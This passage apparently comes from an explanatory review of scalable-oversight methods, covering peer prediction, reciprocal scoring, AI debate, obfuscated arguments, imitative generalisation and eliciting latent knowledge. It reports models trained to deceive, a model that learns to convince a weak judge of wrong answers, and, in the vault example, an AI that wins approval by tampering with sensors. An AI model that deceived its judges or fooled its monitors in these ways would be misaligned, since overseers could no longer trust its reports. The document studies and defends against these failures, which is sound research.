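The same two questions can also help a developer choose between answers. Hosseini and Mandal describe the surprisingly popular rule, under which the developer selects the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its average predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, that answer is "no", although the majority said "yes".

The rule works when an informed minority knows what everyone else believes. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can easily guess that others will say Philadelphia, but people who say Philadelphia rarely suspect that many others disagree.

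Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule in 2017 on questions with known answers. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, these included 50 questions about state capitals and 80 about general knowledge. Dermatologists also classified pictures of skin lesions, and both professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of artworks. MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The groups had 20 to 50 members, according to Nature Asia, so the method doesn't require a very large crowd.

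In most of these tests, some people could have had real knowledge that others lacked. When judges guess whether a cow is content, it is less clear who the informed minority would be. If 35% of the judges give the same wrong answer because they saw a misleading video about cows, and the group expected only 25% to give it, that answer will also be surprisingly popular.

### Comparing judges over many cases

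A developer with hundreds of similar cases doesn't need the predictions. In multi-task peer prediction, the developer pays two judges for agreeing about the same case, then deducts an amount based on how often one judge's answer to one case matches the other's answer to a different case.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are in pain, and judges who study them carefully are right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two such judges agree about the same patient with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their answers about different patients match half the time, so each judge scores 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If both judges mark everyone as comfortable without studying them, their answers always match, whether they are about the same patient or different ones, so each judge scores 1 − 1 = 0.

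This removes the reward for giving the same answer to every question, a strategy that can be attractive when developers pay only for agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as limited and mixed, with results that depend on details such as whether an uninformative strategy is available.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method for questions about the distant future or about policies that nobody has tried. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes.

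The method can reward people for agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three win if they give the same answer. They could agree on 0 without thinking, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, they can win only by doing it too.

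They also consider a forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language. The forecaster may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. If each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the article changes the team's median only if a member who finds it persuades the others. Large teams therefore also need to share what they find.

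Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean.

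| Group | Number of people | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as an answer key, but it did slightly worse when people also had to state their uncertainty. However, the 17 superforecasters whom the others tried to match competed for prizes based on real outcomes, so their incentives still depended on an answer key. The experiment doesn't show that two teams would do as well if each were scored only on how closely it matched the other.

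Earlier in the pandemic, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters had worked this way, estimating how policies such as a mask mandate would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Karger and colleagues had them assume that the government imposed each policy immediately. Without this instruction, a forecaster might predict more deaths under a mandate because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. The teams' estimates converged, but the prize rewarded them for converging, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates were right.

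In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued for using the method on threats to human survival, where feedback comes slowly or never. Superforecasters and subject specialists tried it that year in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they estimated long-range risks and predicted one another's estimates. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median specialist put it at about 6%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

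A superforecaster who wants to match the specialists should predict 6% while still believing 1%. The score can show that this person understands the specialists, but not which group is right. The organisers therefore have to ask for people's own beliefs separately, and the prize doesn't directly reward careful answers to that question.

### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A self-resolving market pays traders according to later forecasts in the same market.

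In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If q is a person's forecast, q′ is the forecast before it and r is the final one, the payment is

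r × ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about 0.17 if the market ends at 80%, and loses about 0.17 if it ends at 40%. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so their opinion is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

Honesty is the best strategy only if there are enough people between each forecaster and the last one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, which uses a simpler payment for agreement, someone believes 49% but says 99%. The next person has almost no information of their own and repeats 99%, so the lie scores −0.055, while the truth would have scored −0.693. If many people with independent information follow, the lie has less effect and honesty becomes the best strategy. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on it and the payments are zero.

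The evidence that such markets work is thin. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports an experiment in which self-resolving and ordinary markets had practically the same average accuracy, perhaps because traders took the question at face value. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. That market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the organisers eventually settled it at its final prices. The review notes that this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the real replications to decide their pay.

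### Training language models on one another's answers

Developers can apply the same formulas to language models, which will answer thousands of questions and predict one another's answers at little cost. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had one model, called the expert, predict another model's answer before and after reading a third model's answer. The third model scores

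ln P(target answer | its own answer) − ln P(target answer)

If reading the model's answer raises the expert's probability for the target answer from 10% to 20%, the model scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A misleading answer that lowers the probability from 10% to 5% scores about −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers in which one had a high peer-prediction score and the other a low one. An expert model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model, produced the scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. An ordinary Llama model changed little under the same training, so the method seems better at restoring honest answers than at teaching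 new facts.

Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert strong enough to work out the answer alone gains little from help, while a weak expert depends on it, so a lie does more damage to its answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers, so a developer still needs an answer key to set up the method.

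The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about how someone feels are probably more like humanities questions than mathematics questions, because people who reason carefully about them can still start from different assumptions.

The training experiment used four copies of the model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four models deceived.

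Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to stop a model from changing its answers to match the user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model after a user had stated an opinion. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The reward for each response was its truth-serum score within that set of 64. The training did not use the correct answers.

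On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers did about as well. When Mytsyk and colleagues left out the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything and the benefit disappeared. They also prove that the formula gives the same reward if every response reports the opposite of what the model believes. They expect training to avoid this because a normal model starts out mostly honest.

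This method moves a model towards its own beliefs, which may be false. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined repeated answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found a wrong consensus in 42–60% of cases. If errors were independent and the questions equally hard, the predicted rate would be 0.6% or less in three of the four tests and 8.8% in the fourth. Letting models talk to one another doesn't reliably help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small models confidently agreed on false claims.

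*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several models to evaluate another model's answers and one another's evaluations, which avoids retraining. The method improved accuracy on factual questions, but no one has extended it to anything else.

### When a shared cue pays better than the truth

All these methods reward what judges have in common, which can include a mistake. If everyone honestly believes that a dolphin's fixed grin shows happiness, and everyone expects the others to say so, the Bayesian truth serum gives each of them a score of zero. The mistake doesn't lower their scores, so they have no reason to look more closely.

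Judges can even score higher by relying on a shared cue than by judging carefully. Suppose half the hospital's patients are frowning, and a frown correctly indicates whether a patient is in pain only 60% of the time. Judges can study each patient, as before, or mark everyone who frowns as in pain. The table gives the scores for both approaches under multi-task peer prediction, and for someone who always knows the truth, such as a spokesperson for the patients.

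| What this judge does | If the others study each patient | If the others follow the frown |
|---|---|---|
| Studies each patient | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Follows the frown | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Knows the truth and reports it | 0.30 | 0.10 |

It is an equilibrium for everyone to study carefully, but so is everyone judging by the frown, which pays almost three times as much and takes less work. Once the others judge by the frown, even someone with perfect knowledge would earn five times as much by doing the same as by reporting what they know. The judgements would then track frowns, so an AI trained on them would learn to prevent frowns.

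One remedy is to give judges different evidence. If one judge sees only the face and the other sees only a record of sleep and movement, the second cannot base a judgement on the frown. If the second judge is still right 80% of the time, the first earns 0.18 for careful study and only 0.06 for relying on the frown. This works when pain is the only thing that links the two kinds of evidence. If a fever makes patients both frown and sleep badly, judges could earn money by detecting fevers. The proof for Srinivasan and colleagues' market relies on a similar condition, that people's information is independent once the truth is fixed.

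Developers can also check some of the answers against trusted labels and pay a bonus for each correct one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that peer prediction can make it harder to motivate careful work this way, because judges who already earn money by following an easy cue have more to lose by giving it up. Suppose studying a patient costs a judge effort worth 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%. Without peer payments, careful study is worthwhile if the bonus, averaged over all correct answers, checked or not, exceeds 0.25. If the developer also pays for peer prediction and everyone else follows the frown, a judge who studies the patient loses 0.44 in peer payments, so the average bonus has to exceed 2.45. If the bonus for each checked correct answer stays the same, the developer would need to check almost ten times as many patients.

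As a related safeguard, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest reserving the last places in their market for people the organiser trusts. Everyone else then has to predict what those people will conclude. For judgements about pain, the trusted people could be clinicians who have spoken to the patient or seen whether a painkiller helped.

Both remedies face the same difficulty with AI systems. A developer could show one judge a model's conversation and another a measurement of its internal activity. But training shaped both the conversation and the activity, so the judges might agree because the model has learned to play a distressed character, and nobody has a trusted label for whether the model feels distress.

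## Helping judges reason about facts they cannot see

An honest, well-paid judge can still lack the evidence to answer a question. Sometimes the evidence exists but is too long or technical for the judge to use, such as a log of 200,000 lines or a proof that only a specialist can follow. An assistant can then find the relevant line, explain it or point to a part the judge can check. At other times no accessible evidence would settle the question, as with the feelings of a patient who can't speak. The assistant can then only help the judge reason from indirect signs, and this help may raise the judge's confidence more than their accuracy.

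### More time to think

The simplest way to help judges is to give them more time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) give the example of a video lecture that looks useful at first, but that hours of checking show to be full of errors. A system trained on quick ratings would recommend it. Because careful ratings take so long to make, they proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought.

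More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In one, they compared quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, they could search the web while deciding whether a politician's statement was true. Each person gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it for several minutes.

The attempt mostly failed. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and they couldn't easily distinguish real differences between people from noise. On the political statements, the best model had a mean squared error of 0.123, barely better than the 0.137 from always predicting 50%. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Current language models would remove one obstacle, since the 2018 models could make little use of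 a question's wording.

Careful judgements can also be wrong, and training even a better model to predict them rewards it for reproducing their mistakes. When Evans and colleagues predicted that everyone would give the true answer with full confidence, the error on the political statements was 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. If a judge has only a photo of a shiny floor, an hour of thought won't reveal whether the robot washed it, and neither will a perfect prediction of the judge's conclusion.

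### Splitting the question into parts

Developers can also divide a hard question into parts that people can answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such method, iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. A fast model then learns to predict the combined answers. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this step to predicting judgements that take people a long time to make. People can then use the model as an assistant on harder questions.

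Take the question of whether a patient who can't speak was in pain last night. An assistant might divide it like this:

| Part of the question | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Did the patient's heart rate fall after the 2 a.m. painkiller? | The monitor's log |
| How often does this happen in patients who say they are in pain, and in patients who say they aren't? | Records of patients who can speak |
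| Does this patient respond to the drug as those patients do? | Partly from the diagnosis, but partly unknown |
| Did the raised heart rate come with a bad feeling? | No record |

Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the log shows that the heart rate fell, and this happens in 80% of speaking patients who report pain and 40% of those who don't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of pain to 67%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

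This assumes that the silent patient resembles the others. If the illness that took away the patient's speech makes the heart rate fall after 80% of doses whether or not the patient is in pain, the log gives no evidence of pain and the answer stays at 50%. The assistant can ask smaller questions about the patient's nerves and diagnosis, but each line of questioning again comes to depend on what silent patients feel, which nobody can see.

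Splitting the question still helps, because it separates the guess from the parts that someone can look up. It works better on the question of whether a software agent hid a failed installation, because an inspector could check every part of that question by opening a file.

### Debating a text that the judge can't read

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers tested whether debate can help a judge who lacks the evidence by giving only the debaters a text.

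*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that software had verified. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

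*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with language models as debaters. A tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

| Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 50% by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 50% by guessing | 80% | 78% |
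| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges had to decide without reading most of it. With a single human adviser, 52% of judges' mistakes involved a dishonest adviser who withheld the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

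Much of the judges' accuracy came from verified quotations. With a language model as judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

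A quotation tool proves only that the quoted words are in the text. This was enough for the stories because the text determined the right answer. But an agent that discards error messages can quote its log accurately and still mislead the judge. In a debate about the silent patient's pain, neither side has a text that contains the answer.

### Debate without a hidden text

Experiments in which debaters have no private text give weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. However, there were only two possible answers, so guessing again would have raised people's accuracy to about 50%. With language models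 as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. When no information is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

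In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised peak accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. These results are encouraging for technical questions, where a critic can point to a faulty line, but a critic can't do that when the question is about pain or distant consequences.

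Style can also change a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories they hadn't read. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, flawed logic or a strong early impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one language model, so the figure measures the effect of selected rhetoric, not typical rhetoric. Training could select arguments in a similar way if more persuasive arguments earned more reward.

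Debaters may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify, and reports that judges' accuracy improved by 12.9% on average. This method also needs points that someone can verify.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate and splitting can be combined. Suppose one AI proposes a large change to a program and another claims the change contains a fault. They narrow the dispute to one function, then to one line, then to which version of a library the company uses. A person can check the version without understanding the program. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that how much of a debate a judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the underlying calculation, so doubling the calculation adds little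 work for the judge.

A dishonest debater can win this kind of debate by making an argument whose error is hard to find. For example, an argument might have 1,000 parts, one of them false, with neither debater able to tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to choose a part to challenge, and a random choice finds the error one time in 1,000. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

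*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task in a debate. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches something a person can judge. If the prover doesn't know where its own error is, it can't reliably say which probability is wrong, so on average it gains almost nothing by lying. The estimator can keep that gain small using about as much computation as the prover.

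The method also rejects some true arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument with ten independent steps, all of which must hold, is 60% likely to succeed if each step is 95% likely, but only 35% likely if each is 90% likely. Arguments supported by many independent pieces of evidence are more stable. Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Commenting on the protocol's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, where the aim was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones even when both are fragile.

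For hidden states, debate is weakest at the last step, when a person judges. If everyone mistakes a dolphin's grin for happiness, the prover can steer the debate to the grin. Irving agreed in the same discussion that systematic human bias can break the method. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

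Even occasional misjudgements can cause a learner to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned than in computing power, and studies how debaters learn what is true from a judge's verdicts. It describes problems where a learner need make no more than d mistakes with a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large.

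Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on long reading passages and report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But both models had only one billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a capable model would do.

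### Writing down the background knowledge

Judges may lack general knowledge as well as particular facts. A nurse who has never worked with silent patients may not know what their restlessness usually means. Imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes proposed in 2020 and 2021, is meant to supply such knowledge in a form people can check.

In ordinary training, developers fit a model to patients who can say how they feel and hope that it will also be right about those who can't. The model might learn that everyone on the surgical ward is in pain, and nobody could read this from its parameters. In imitative generalisation, the AI instead searches for written notes, z, about how the world works. People judge how plausible the notes are and how likely each known label would be if they were true. The AI looks for the notes with the highest score:

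score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here xᵢ is a case, such as a patient's record, and yᵢ is its known label. People then use the winning notes to label the silent patients, and a model learns from those labels.

Suppose notes about frowning let people predict the known labels with 60% accuracy, while notes about sleep and movement allow 80%. Over 100 patients, with well-calibrated predictions, the log probabilities of the labels sum to about −67 and −50. If people had initially thought the notes about frowning ten times as plausible, that would add only 2.3 to the first sum, so the notes about sleep and movement would still score about 15 higher.

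The method takes a lot of human time because people have to assess each set of notes against each case. Assessing 1,000 sets against 100 patients' cases, at two minutes per judgement, would take more than 3,000 hours, and realistic notes on medicine could fill many books. Developers would have to train models to imitate these assessments, and split up the work or use debate to help people assess long notes.

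An AI's notes mainly fail to help judges when the AI has information that can't be written in a form people understand. For example, an AI might detect pain from a pattern in the heartbeat that nobody can put into words. The notes would leave out the pattern, and people would mislabel patients even though the AI had the information. Developers would then have to extract it another way, perhaps from the AI's internal activity.

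When the labels describe experience, the known ones are also only self-reports, so notes that explain what patients say can score as well as notes that explain what they feel. If two sets of notes fit the patients who speak equally well but disagree about those who don't, people choose between them by what seems plausible.

### Dividing facts from values

One response to all these difficulties is to let AI supply the facts while people judge what matters. Lang and Forré's correction for mistaken beliefs already does this. The system detects which features are present, and the judges' ratings determine how much each one is worth.

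Supporters of this division argue that people are, by definition, the source of information about human values. On their view, an action doesn't match human values if nobody would endorse it even after discussion, expert advice and time to think, however well the AI reasons. Critics say that people's answers change with the framing of a question and with what they have recently read. An AI that could predict a committee's decision might not need to convene the committee, and asking real people would give the AI a chance to manipulate them. But nobody could check the predictions without sometimes asking people.

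A deeper objection is that whoever supplies the facts influences the judgement. Suppose an AI truthfully tells an unemployed person that 70% of people who finish a course find a better job, but doesn't mention that 40% drop out. If dropouts gain nothing, someone who enrols has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of finding a better job. A person who wants at least an even chance will enrol after hearing only the 70% figure and decline after hearing both, even though their values are the same in each case.

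An opposing AI could mention the people who drop out, just as debaters supplied what a dishonest adviser had left out. The person could also write a list of questions before learning which option the AI favours, though they may not know what to ask. Neither remedy fully separates facts from values, because which facts are relevant depends partly on what matters. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might also persuade a judge to frame an ambiguous question in a way that goes against the judge's own interests. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that people could solve alignment by simply asking a truthful AI what is right.

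Developers can at least measure how much a summary steers judges by giving two groups accurate summaries of the same case that emphasise different facts. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of facts has affected the ratings, and a reward model trained on one group's ratings would learn that summary's emphasis as part of what people value.

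## Asking the AI what it knows about the hidden state

If people judge what matters using facts supplied by an AI, wrong or missing facts can lead them to judge badly. The AI may also have inferred more than it reports. For example, to predict what a hospital's monitors will show overnight, a model may have to infer that a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger. A nurse who knew this would stop trusting the readings, but a model trained only to predict the readings has not been trained to report the problem.

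Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. The name is usually shortened to ELK. They looked for a training method that would make a model report what it knows, however it turns out to work internally.

### The guarded diamond

The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and traps. The AI's predictor takes recent footage from a camera and a list of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. People rate the forecast footage. The AI then searches many lists of actions and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate highest.

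People can follow some of these plans, such as closing a trapdoor when a robber comes in, but others are far too complicated. One of those might let the robber take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. People would approve the plan because the forecast would show a diamond on its pedestal. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the system would then search for plans that look right on every camera. Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on a contest between people who add sensors and an AI that finds ways round them.

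The forecast is accurate, which gives the developers some hope. Once the photograph is in place, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room, so a predictor that had missed the photograph would forecast an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but in a clear case like this, they say the predictor knows about it because something in its calculations tracks the photograph and makes the forecast more accurate.

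To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter to answer as people do while a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what is happening. They can't train it on plans that nobody understands, because they don't know the right answers. They hope it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

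### Two reporters with the same training loss

Training might produce a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and gives the matching description.

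Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the predicted footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in front of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a photograph that fools everyone | No | Yes |

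The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. The reporters therefore have the same training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If the developers end up with the human simulator, its answers will confirm that the photograph is accurate, and the system can again get approval by fooling the camera.

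Labelling errors make the human simulator fit the labels better than the translator does. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, and each reporter gives a 99% probability to the answer it favours. The simulator makes the same 20 mistakes, so it matches every label and has a total log loss of about 10 (1,000 × −ln 0.99). The translator answers those 20 questions correctly and incurs a loss of about 4.6 (−ln 0.01) on each, for a total of about 102. Training would strongly favour the simulator, for the same reason that ordinary RLHF learns the judge's estimate of the return rather than the return itself. Developers can leave out cases that people feel unsure about, but not those where people are confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels and ask whether training would produce the translator even then.

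### Harder training cases

ARC treats the search for a method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would fail. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. ARC chose this strict rule because a method that works on today's models might stop working soon after AI systems become more capable than people.

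The builder might ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer's judgement would get the answer wrong, so the translator has an advantage.

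The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match every label the translator matches, but it would fail when a more capable AI used a weakness that no person could have thought of, such as an effect in the transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

The builder could also give people AI assistants to improve their understanding. The same difficulty arises if the predictor learns things that the assistants can't explain with a reasonable amount of computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain to a biologist why they fold that way. The reporter could then simulate a person with excellent assistants and miss whatever that person would miss. Imitative generalisation might find better notes for people to reason with, but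 the best notes could describe the world without any term that corresponds to "diamond".

### Penalising the human simulator

If the two reporters answer every training question equally well, developers can still choose between them based on how they work. To do this, developers add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training loss and hope that it is larger for the human simulator than for the translator.

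Penalising complexity during training might favour a translator over a human simulator, because a simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks, while a translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's calculations. But finding a concept can be complicated too. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator needs rules that lead from fields to atoms, then to molecules and then to people before it can count the people in a room. Those rules could be more complex than a model of a person.

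A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the footage, but even looking things up takes time if the predictor is very large. If simulating a person's reasoning takes a million steps, and the translator needs one step for every thousand quantities in the predictor, the simulator is faster once the predictor contains more than a billion quantities. Developers could try to find questions that are easy for someone who knows what happened but hard to answer by simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule this out and considered it more hopeful than most approaches.

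Developers could also penalise the use of downstream variables, the quantities that the predictor calculates last, ending with the forecast footage. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later tears. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated it, but the simulator needs the later calculation of whether the tear will be visible on camera.

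The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Here it would stop early and report that the diamond is safe.

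Developers could also penalise a human simulator for working with many different predictors. A translator works with only one predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language, but a human simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it would work with many. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and answering with nonsense if it isn't. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe. Even a huge system can be easy to describe, such as an enormous number of particles governed by a few physical laws.

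### Checking whether the answers fit together

A human simulator can give a believable answer in every case and still produce an odd pattern across many cases. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will steal the diamond unless the AI stops the theft. Across all plans in their example, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time.

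Some plans have a harmless-looking property, X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory, so it assigns tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. People can see X in the list of actions but don't know what it does, so they still assign tampering a probability of 1%.

When X is present, the diamond appears safe in about 50% of forecasts, nearly always because of tampering. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%. The two are independent here, so it reports both in about 0.5% of cases (0.49 × 0.01).

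The human simulator also starts from forecasts in which the diamond appears safe half the time, but it explains them as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, at 1% each. The simulator therefore splits the 50% evenly, reporting tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It rarely reports both, because either one alone explains the footage.

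| Reporter, when X is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
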